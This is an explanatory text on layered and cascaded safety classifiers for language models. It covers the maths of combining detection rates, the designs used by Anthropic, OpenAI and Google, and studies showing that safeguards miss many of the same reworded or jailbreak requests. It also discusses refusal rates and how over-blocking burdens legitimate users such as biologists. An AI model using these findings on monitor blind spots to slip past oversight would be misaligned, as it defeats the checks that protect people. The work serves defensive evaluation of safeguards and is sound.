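With a single classifier, a developer who lowers the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more legitimate ones. A cascade eases this trade-off. A classifier that needs little computation checks everything and passes suspicious items to one that needs more. In the simplest design, the system blocks an item only if both classifiers flag it. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computation and perhaps adds a short delay, but doesn't lead to a refusal unless the second stage makes the same mistake.

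Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for detecting objects in images. Its first layer used little computation to reject the great majority of negative examples, leaving the heavier computation for ambiguous ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now use versions of the same design to monitor language models.

### Why the rates multiply

Let TPR₁ and FPR₁ be the first stage's rates on all traffic, and TPR₂ and FPR₂ the second stage's rates on the items that the first stage flagged. For the whole cascade,

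TPR = TPR₁ × TPR₂

FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂

In an invented example, the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones. The second stage then flags 95% of the harmful exchanges that the first stage flagged, and 1% of the harmless ones it flagged.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 98 | 49,995 |
| Also flagged by the second stage, and blocked | 93 | 500 |

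The cascade has a sensitivity of 93.1% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges, which is more than any company's chatbot could refuse, but this rate is acceptable because the second stage clears 99% of these false alarms.

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the items that the first stage let through. If the first stage caught only 80% of harmful exchanges, the cascade could catch no more than 80%. Misses also accumulate as a developer adds stages. Ten stages that each flag 99% of the harmful items they receive would together catch 90%, and ten that each flag 90% would catch only 35%.

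The formulas work only with conditional rates, but developers often measure each classifier separately on all traffic. Suppose the second-stage classifier would flag 0.1% of harmless exchanges if it ran on all of them. Multiplying that by the first stage's 5% false positive rate gives 0.005%, which is correct only if the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated. A medical student's question about a dangerous virus, for example, is likely to trigger both. If the first stage flagged every harmless exchange that the second would flag, the cascade's false positive rate would be 0.1%.

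Overlapping mistakes have the opposite effect on sensitivity. If the two classifiers catch 98% and 95% of harmful exchanges when used alone, the cascade catches 95% when the first stage misses only exchanges that the second would also have missed, and 93% when they miss none of the same exchanges.

### How low the first threshold can go

The best threshold for a single classifier was where the likelihood ratio equals k = (1 − P)·B / (P·M), with P the base rate, B the cost of a false block and M the cost of a miss. In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage costs only the second check, c, plus the chance that this check also goes wrong. A correct flag is worth slightly less than before, because the second stage may still let the item through. The first stage's threshold should therefore sit where the likelihood ratio equals

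k₁ = (1 − P)·(c + FPR₂·B) / [P·(TPR₂·M − c)]

In the earlier case, where one request in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, k was about 100 for a single classifier. If the second stage has the conditional rates in the table above, and a check is a thousandth as bad as a false block, k₁ is only about 1.2. This assumes that the second stage handles borderline items as well as it handles the rest.

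Youden's J peaks where the likelihood ratio is 1, so maximising J is nearly the right rule for this first stage, although it led to far too many refusals when a flag meant a block. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the best single threshold caught 48.6% of harmful requests, and the loss was equivalent to 6,300 false blocks per million requests. If the same classifier ran at its J-maximising threshold as the first stage of this cascade, the system would catch about 89%, and the loss would fall to about 1,900. The gain comes entirely from the second stage, whose accuracy is an assumption in this example.

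### Anthropic's 2025 classifiers

Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain banned chemicals. Anthropic used these rules to generate artificial examples and trained two classifiers on them, one to check requests and one to check answers as the model wrote them. Either classifier could stop an exchange on its own, so the pair wasn't a cascade.

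According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of its later work, this system added 23.7% to compute costs and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly one extra refusal in every 260 queries. Both increases made the system hard to justify for a product with many ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues set out to reduce them while closing gaps that red-teamers had found.

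### From one exchange classifier to two stages

Cunningham and colleagues needed no new training method for their first step, the exchange classifier. They applied the kind of classifier they already used for requests, a version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, to whole exchanges. The old output classifier had been a smaller model, so using Haiku for answers accounts for the 50% rise in computation. Repeatedly checking an answer as it grew would have taken far more computation without prompt caching, which stores the results of processing earlier text so that the classifier only has to process the new part.

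In the second step, Cunningham and colleagues trained a new exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and put an internal model that cost about a third as much in front of it. They set the first-stage threshold so that the internal model flagged the vast majority of attacks in internal red-teaming data. They set the second-stage threshold so that the exchange classifier, running by itself, flagged at most 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The cascade therefore couldn't flag more than 0.1% of those conversations, whatever the first stage flagged.

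About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c₁ + e·c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and e is the share of exchanges escalated. If the second stage costs 1 unit, this gives 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Escalating fewer exchanges could therefore save at most another 23%. Any larger saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

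This system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a threefold saving to the updated second-stage classifier alone, which leaves roughly a factor of two for the cascade itself.

### Adding the probe

The third step replaced the first-stage language model with a linear probe. The probe produces a score throughout the answer. When the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier trained from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

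z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the raw score that the function σ converts to a value between 0 and 1. A positive logit means the classifier rates harm as more likely than not, and logits further from zero indicate more confidence.

Suppose the system refuses when the combined score is above 0, and the text classifier gives an escalated exchange a score of −3, which on its own would classify the exchange as harmless. With a probe score of 2, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer continues. With a probe score of 4, the combined score is 2.20 − 1.35 = 0.85, and the system refuses. A high enough probe score can therefore outweigh the text classifier's score. The multiplication rule still holds if TPR₂ and FPR₂ describe the combined score, because a refusal requires both an escalation and a combined score above the final threshold.

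Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score because the probe and the text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do. The probe's ranking of about 7,000 red-team exchanges agreed less with the Haiku classifier's ranking than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers.

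They chose the weights for these comparisons using the same exchanges they used to report the results, which can make a combination look better than it would on new exchanges. The risk seems small here because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

On the same exchanges, a cascade of this kind was more robust than running the Haiku classifier on everything, and it used a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, a hundredfold saving means escalating about 1% of exchanges. In the deployed system, the probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, so the saving over running the Haiku classifier on everything was about 18-fold.

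### What the headline figures describe

The paper's best-known figures are a fortyfold cut in computation and a 0.05% refusal rate. Both describe the final system, but the comparisons behind them use different baselines. The table compares the final system with earlier ones. Its first row shows Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, not the original.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic sent to second stage | Live queries refused |
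|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | – | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

The fortyfold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier (150/3.5 ≈ 43), which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the input and output pair, and eightfold relative to the earlier cascade. The eightfold figure matches the compute formula. Replacing the first-stage language model with a probe removes 77% of the earlier cascade's compute, and cutting escalations from 10% to 5.5% nearly halves the rest.

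Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4. The same second stage would add a larger percentage to the cost of serving a cheaper model.

The final system was clearly the cheapest, and red-teamers found the fewest serious vulnerabilities per query in it, but its measured refusal rate was not the lowest. Anthropic describes its 0.05% rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system. The drop is only about a third relative to the rebuilt version, which refused 0.073% of live queries. The exchange classifier and the earlier cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system. However, these systems protected different models, so differences of about 0.01 percentage points may come from the traffic instead of the classifiers.

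### Why a refusal rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but in the paper it is a flag rate, which also counts harmful queries. To calculate the false positive rate, someone would have to decide which refused queries were harmless.

The difference can be large even when harm is rare. Suppose the system has a flag rate of 0.05% and catches 90% of harmful queries. If one query in 10,000 is harmful, correct refusals make up 0.009% of traffic and mistaken ones 0.041%, so 18% of refusals are justified. If five in 10,000 are harmful, correct refusals make up 0.045% of traffic and mistaken ones 0.005%, so 90% are justified.

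Anthropic could estimate the false positive rate by having experts label a random sample of the refused queries. Estimating sensitivity would be much harder, because the missed queries are in the 99.95% of traffic that the system let through, and reviewers might read many thousands of ordinary conversations before finding one.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users get refused. If 1% of queries were about biology or chemistry, and all the refusals fell within that 1%, the system would refuse 5% of those queries. A microbiologist who asked 20 such questions a day would expect one refusal a day, while people who only asked about other subjects would get none.

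The measurement also came from a shadow deployment, in which a system processes live traffic without acting on its verdicts. The rate could be different if the system actually refused requests, because some users would reword a blocked question and try again.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI's cascade for GPT-6 Astra uses a classifier that checks for topic rather than harm, followed by a reasoning monitor. The July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks, describes an earlier version of these two tiers that covered only biology. In that version, the tiers checked users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers.

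OpenAI tested the tiers separately, on different data.

| | Topical classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Content to be detected | Anything related to biology | High-risk biology, among other biology |
| Test data | Similar to live traffic | Deliberately difficult cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | Manual, by biology experts |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

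OpenAI set the topical classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content, and a minimum sensitivity like this suits a first stage. The classifier's recall and precision together determine how many items reach the second tier, the reasoning monitor. For every 100 biology items in the traffic, the classifier escalates 96, along with about 34 items on other subjects, so the monitor has to check about 130.

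Multiplying the two classifiers' recall figures gives the share of dangerous content that the system catches only if both were measured on the same dangerous requests, with the second measured only on those that the topical classifier had escalated. The figures here were measured on different content, so their product of 80% (0.960 × 0.838) is not a valid estimate. The topical classifier catches 96% of all biology content, including homework. Its recall on dangerous requests could be higher, because they tend to use technical language, or lower, because some users disguise the subject. The reasoning monitor's 83.8% comes from a test set that includes jailbreaks an earlier version had missed, so it probably understates how well the monitor handles plainly worded requests.

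The reasoning monitor's precision on a set of difficult cases doesn't carry over to live traffic either. Harmful content is much rarer in live traffic, which lowers precision, but ordinary biology questions are easier to recognize as harmless, which raises it.

People can agree more easily on whether a conversation is about biology than on whether it is dangerous, which gives a topic filter a clear advantage over a first stage that looks for harm. The drawback is that the second tier's workload grows with the amount of legitimate biology. The filter clears nearly all traffic on a general chatbot, but on a platform for biologists it would clear almost none, and the company would pay to run the reasoning monitor on nearly every message. Anthropic's probe could still clear most of that traffic, despite its higher flag rate on harmless scientific requests.

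OpenAI has since added activation-based classifiers for two of its models, according to the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI reports there that the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. Like a flag rate, that figure doesn't show whether the increase comes from better detection or a lower threshold. OpenAI acknowledges the friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

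For GPT-6 Astra, the first tier combines activation-based topical classifiers with an updated version of the older topical classifier. If any of them flags content, it goes to the second tier. This makes the first tier less likely to miss something but leads to more escalations. The second tier is a specially trained reasoning model that OpenAI describes as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. That open model did no better than chance in LatchBio's small test of biology tasks, but a model trained for OpenAI's own threat taxonomy could perform very differently.

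For Astra, OpenAI also changed its testing to evaluate the cascade's two tiers end to end, which avoids multiplying rates from unrelated tests. The test cases are still deliberately challenging. They include borderline examples from live traffic, conversations found by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour that rarely appears in real use. OpenAI can use the results to compare versions of the monitor, but not to estimate how many ordinary biologists it will block.

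### Google's probes for Gemini

Unlike the others, Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting cyberattack requests lets the probe block some requests on its own. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. A request at or below the lower threshold passes, and one at or above the upper threshold counts as an attack. A language model with a fixed detection prompt classifies the requests in between. The cascade monitors only what users send to Gemini, not Gemini's answers.

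The multiplication rule needs an extra term here, because an item no longer has to be flagged twice:

TPR = share of harmful items at or above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × the language model's TPR on those items

The false positive rate has the same formula, with harmless items in place of harmful ones. The language model can't correct a false alarm above the upper threshold, so that threshold has to be strict. The upper threshold is useful mainly because the probe may be more reliable than the language model on requests where the probe's score is extreme. Skipping the second check for obvious attacks also saves a little money, but not much, since attacks are a tiny part of traffic.

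The two components' individual error rates may explain why they are useful together. The language model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the probe is the one Kramár and colleagues selected for their further tests.

| Test set | Error counted | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
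| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and Flash both catch about 91% of short attack requests. The probe does better on known jailbreaks and on harmless security questions, such as how a past breach happened. Flash does better on long conversations and new jailbreaks. The table gives the probe's miss rates at a single threshold. In the cascade, some of those missed attacks would score between the two thresholds and go to Flash, but any that scored below the lower one would still get through.

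Kramár and colleagues summarize performance with a weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a miss. The probe's error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. Another of their probes had an error of 2.50% in their main table, higher than Flash's, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share raised the error again, which is consistent with the probe being more accurate on clear cases.

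The paper also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every request cost the same to check, using Flash for 8% of requests would cost about a twelfth as much as using it for all of them. The reported figure must therefore come from a setting that escalates fewer requests, or from one where the escalated requests are much shorter than average.

The saving in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy. The error bars overlap for most settings, and the researchers used the test data to draw the curve of computation against error. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter. Even if the cascade is no more accurate than Flash, it gets similar results with a small fraction of the computation. Google has drawn on these findings in deploying probes in Gemini products. However, the results come from prepared test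 sets, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05% of live queries.

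## Whether layers fail together

In a cascade that blocks only what both stages flag, false positive rates multiply and misses accumulate. Developers also rely on layers that can each stop a request alone, such as the model's refusals and a classifier that checks its answers. With these layers, false positives accumulate, and miss rates multiply if the layers fail independently. That independence is doubtful, and in 2026 several researchers measured how far real safeguards depart from it.

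### When any layer can block

Let p₁ and p₂ be two layers' miss rates (1 minus sensitivity), and f₁ and f₂ their false positive rates. If the layers' errors are unrelated,

combined miss rate = p₁ × p₂

combined FPR = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂)

Suppose two layers each have 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 20% × 20% = 4% of harmful requests and block 1.99% of harmless ones. Ten such layers would in theory miss about one harmful request in ten million but also block 9.6% of harmless ones.

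Some of the improvement from a second layer comes from blocking more requests. The developer could instead have lowered the first layer's threshold until it blocked 2% of harmless requests by itself. In Karne's tests, that change cut the guard model WildGuard's misses from 177 to 133 out of 344. A fair test of a second layer therefore holds the combined false positive rate fixed.

### Correlated misses

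For two layers that check the same request, the combined miss rate is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this formula to define when stacking safeguards pays. The correlation is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. It is negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

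For the two layers with 80% sensitivity, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, to the share of harmful requests that both miss. That share becomes 12%, three times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

| Correlation between misses | Harmful requests both layers miss | Second layer's sensitivity on what the first misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
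| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

When both layers miss equally often, the figure in the last column is the second layer's overall sensitivity multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves what the second layer contributes.

Correlated misses can change whether the second layer is worth having. In the earlier case where k, the weight on false positives, was about 10, a layer had to add more than about 10 points of sensitivity for each point of false positives it added. The second layer adds 0.99 points of false positives. It adds 16 points of sensitivity if the misses are independent, which is enough, but only 8 at a correlation of 0.5, which isn't.

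When false positives are correlated, users have fewer harmless requests blocked overall, because the layers block many of the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined false positive rate in the example would be about 1.5% instead of 2%.

A low correlation doesn't prove that two layers fail independently. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful requests, and the other misses 50%, including all of that 5%. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet the correlation between the two layers' misses is only 0.23. A correlation of 1 is possible only when the two miss rates are equal.

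### Common causes

Reliability engineers often describe shared failure with a beta factor instead of a correlation. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls this the standard treatment of common-cause failure. In its simplest form, a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats every layer at once, and the rest are independent. For n layers that each miss a share p of harmful requests,

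combined miss rate ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

With two layers that each have a miss rate of 20% and β = 0.5, the model gives a combined miss rate of 10% + 1% = 11%, close to the 12% from a correlation of 0.5. The model is most useful for larger stacks. Adding layers shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so in this example no number of layers could bring the combined miss rate below 10%.

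Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add no protection. In the beta-factor model, where β is the share of failures that have a common cause, a β of 0.1 makes all ten fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as under independence. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

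### Programs written separately

The doubt that layers fail independently comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. The method assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written independently from one specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same difficult places.

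Eckhardt and Lee had already worked out how this could happen without any contact between the teams. Some inputs are hard for everyone. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that two programs, or two safety classifiers, fail on input x, then their joint failure rate is

average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both classifiers. Suppose each classifier misses 80% of the hardest fifth of harmful requests and 5% of the rest, so each misses 20% overall. Even if their errors are independent on each request, together they miss 0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 13%, rather than the 20% × 20% = 4% expected if all requests were equally hard. Two classifiers can therefore have strongly correlated misses even if they share no code, training data or developer.

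The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that programs written by teams forced to use different methods could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The agents produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. Ghanem reports substantial shared failure in two such repetitions from 2026.

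### The requests a model answers

The model itself is the most important layer to compare a safety classifier with, because blocking requests the model already refuses adds no protection. Karne therefore measured the classifier's sensitivity separately on requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

The test used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three wordings with the same intent. Two people checked a sample of 100 requests and judged that the three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, replied eight times to each version, and Karne counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the requested help. The model answered 340 requests in one wording, 71 in another and 12 in the third. Of the requests it refused in the third wording, it answered 344 in at least one of the others.

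Most of those answers were harmful. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Human annotators judged 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of those harmful.

Karne tested seven classifiers, each at the threshold that flags 1% of WildChat prompts. Four were guard models. The other three used Gemma's activations: a linear probe, an attention probe that learns which tokens matter most, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. The sensitivities below are for the wording that the model answered most often.

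| Classifier | Sensitivity on refused requests | Sensitivity on answered requests | Let through, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

All seven classifiers caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. The attention probe did best on the refused requests but caught fewer than a quarter of the answered ones.

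An ordinary benchmark could badly misrank these classifiers. When requests used the wording that the model almost always refuses, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 76% of them, fewer than any other classifier, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 94%. But of the 344 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard let through the fewest and Llama Guard 3 the most.

Changing the threshold doesn't remove the gap. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the guard models' sensitivity was on average 3.5 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones. At 10%, it was still 1.7 times as high.

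The harm grades are evidence against one possible explanation, that the model answers milder requests, which the classifiers are right to flag less often. A breakdown by subject is also evidence against it, because the four guards together caught refused requests more often than answered ones in all eight categories of harm. The pattern was weaker with a second model, Qwen3-32B, for which sensitivity on refused requests was 1.0 to 3.4 times as high as on answered ones, depending on the guard.

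The study is weaker evidence about biological misuse. Karne dropped 29 requests, most of them biological, because the language model that prepared the wordings refused to process them. The study also used only single-message requests in English, so it doesn't cover other languages or harm that develops over a conversation.

### Adding a second classifier

Karne tested all 21 possible pairs of the seven classifiers, blocking a request if either member of the pair flagged it. With each classifier at its own 1% threshold, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together let through 108 of the 344 requests, 45 fewer than the 153 that got past gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. When gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold was lowered to give the same false positive rate, it let through 116 on its own, so adding WildGuard stopped only 8 more requests.

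Karne then tightened the thresholds so that each pair flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts in total. None of the 21 pairs beat the best single classifier. The best pair, again WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 163 requests (95% confidence interval 145 to 180). The paper gives both 153 and 162 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone, whose verdicts vary between runs, so the pair and the single classifier did about equally well. All seven classifiers together, held to the same 1% limit, let through 184.

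Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if the classifiers had failed independently. Karne argues that stacking fails because the classifiers miss the same kind of requests, but correlation between their misses explains only part of the poor result. The best pair missed 163 requests together, only 14 more than the 149 expected from independent failures, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Even with independent failures, the pair would barely have beaten gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

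Sharing the false positive budget did more harm. Keeping the total at 1% required a stricter threshold for each classifier, which lowered its sensitivity. All the classifiers did poorly on these 344 requests, and this is the clearest sign of their common weakness. Which of the 344 each one missed was much closer to independent of what the others missed.

Converting the two guards' scores to ranks and averaging them worked better than blocking a request whenever either guard flagged it. With averaging, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard let through 133 requests at the same 1% rate. But this was the only one of the 21 pairs for which averaging beat the best single classifier, and Karne compared all the pairs on the same requests, so some of the gain may be luck.

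### Retraining one classifier

Karne got a much larger improvement by retraining a single guard, Qwen3Guard, on 450 of the 647 requests. The other 197 served as the test set. After each round of training, Karne reset the threshold to flag 1% of the WildChat calibration prompts. The three columns on the right give false positive rates on other harmless prompts.

| Added training data | Sensitivity on answered requests | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, prompts with altered wording | FPR, XSTest |
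|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 97.8% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 88.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, with extra harmless requests and a penalty | 87.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training the guard on all three wordings of the harmful requests raised its sensitivity to almost 98%. But the guard had learned to treat a style of wording as a sign of harm, and it flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in that style. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data, that rate fell to 1.1% and sensitivity was near 89%.

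Retraining still increased false positives on XSTest's 250 safe but alarmingly worded questions. The original guard flagged about 1 of them, and the retrained one flagged about 23. The version in the last row flagged about 12. It had also trained on harmless requests with alarming words, and its training penalised changes to the original guard's scores on harmless text. Microbiologists often use alarming words, so for a biology service the XSTest column may be a better guide than the rate on ordinary chat.

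Karne also tried a more obvious remedy for false positives, adding 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from the public collection OR-Bench, to the harmful requests in their original wording. But the resulting guard caught only 3.5% of the answered requests.

The original Qwen3Guard let through 78% of the 88 test requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. The version in the last row of the table let through 8%. No pair of classifiers produced nearly as large an improvement, but this version also raises more false alarms on harmless questions that contain alarming words.

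### What a layer adds to the others

Karne's results suggest measuring a layer's value by its sensitivity on the harmful requests that the other layers let through. If the existing layers miss a share p of harmful requests, and a new layer catches a share s of those misses, the share of all harmful requests caught rises by p × s. A classifier with 95% sensitivity in a standalone test adds nothing if the 5% of harmful requests it misses are the same ones the model answers.

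Yang calculated what individual layers add in a different setting, the gates that check an AI agent's actions. An agent is a model that uses software tools, and a gate can block actions such as deleting a company's database. The study covers 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns, and the others were four language models used as judges.

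The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the harmful actions would have got past both, and 1.3% did. Two judges each missed 10.5%, so 1.1% would have got past both if their misses were independent, but 5.2% did. The correlation between two judges' misses ranged from 0.15 to 0.60, depending on the pair and on how Yang counted referrals to a human. The correlation between the rules' misses and a judge's ranged from −0.04 to 0.05.

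Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two layers in the earlier example, with 20% miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, count as 1.3 layers. Two of Yang's judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1, if a referral to a human counts as a miss.

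Standalone tests would not have shown this difference, because the rules caught 86% of the harmful actions and the judges caught 87% on average. For each possible group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the group's misses the rules or the remaining judge would catch. The rules caught 86 of the 98 misses (88%), almost the same as their overall rate, while the remaining judge caught 22 (22%). Some actions count more than once in these totals because the groups overlap. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, the gap is smaller, at 76% for the rules and 51% for the remaining judge.

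A layer can improve without improving the stack. An additional set of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed.

The rules had an advantage in this test because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after finding gaps with another. On the third collection, which covers subjects the rules weren't written for, they missed 52.9%, compared with about 6% on each of the others. A layer that misses half of what it should catch can't add much, even if it fails independently of the other layers. Yang also tried to show statistically that the rules and judges fail independently, but couldn't. Nobody tried to get past the gates in this test, so an attacker who knew the rules might do much better.

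Measuring a layer's added value becomes harder as the other layers improve, because fewer misses remain to test it on. Yang's five layers together missed only 2 of the 560 harmful actions. The true joint miss rate for such actions could be between about 0.04% and 1.3%, and we can learn almost nothing from two examples about what a sixth layer would add.

### Seven layers under attack

Yang compares the judges' correlations with those in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, where the correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across fifteen pairs in a seven-layer stack. In the revised version, the correlations for the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model range from 0.49 to 0.65.

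Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model, with prompts optimised against each safeguard. The average correlation between safeguards was 0.585. Much of this arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than because the safeguards had the same weaknesses. When the researchers ran the attack repeatedly on the model without any safeguards, the average correlation between two runs was 0.62. After they adjusted for how easy each request was, the average correlation between safeguards fell to 0.171.

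These figures can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses either, because each safeguard was tested on different prompts. The researchers therefore attacked the assembled stack. Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 57% of attacks. The best of those six let through 65% on its own, and combining the results of the separate tests predicted 47% for all six. Stacking the six layers thus helped less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. With the guard model included, the full stack let through 2%, compared with 3% for the guard model alone.

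The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts in one set and 398 of 400 from OR-Bench. On the first set, the layers refused between 8 and 39 prompts each when run separately, and 60 prompts were refused by at least one layer. The stack's 83 refusals included 23 prompts that no layer had refused by itself. Two of the layers change how the model generates its answer instead of only scoring text, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The formula for combined false positives can therefore underestimate the rate when layers affect one another.

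### Layers that use different information

A defender of layered safeguards can reply that these tests mostly combine similar layers, and that layers using different information should fail together less often. Yang's comparison between rules and judges supports this, though less strongly on unfamiliar data. On 558 risky pieces of code from another research team, all the layers missed most cases, and when rules were paired with a judge, their failures were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

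Using judges from different companies helped much less. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its misses had correlations of 0.40 to 0.50 with those of the other four judges, compared with 0.06 with those of the rules. All five judges are language models that assess the same text, so switching vendors does little to change the information they use.

Karne's data allow another test, because guard models process text and the other three classifiers use activations. With each pair limited to a 1% false positive rate, the average excess of joint misses over the number that independence predicts was:

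| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Average excess, of 344 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model and activation classifier | 12 | 7 |
| Two guard models | 6 | 9.5 |
| Two activation classifiers | 3 | 15 |

The mixed pairs had the least overlap between their misses, which fits the reply. Anthropic similarly found that errors were more independent between its probe and text classifier than between two text classifiers. But the differences in Karne's data are small compared with the confidence interval for a single pair, which extends about 17 requests in each direction. And the best pair consisted of two guard models, whose higher sensitivity on these requests outweighed the slightly greater overlap between their misses.

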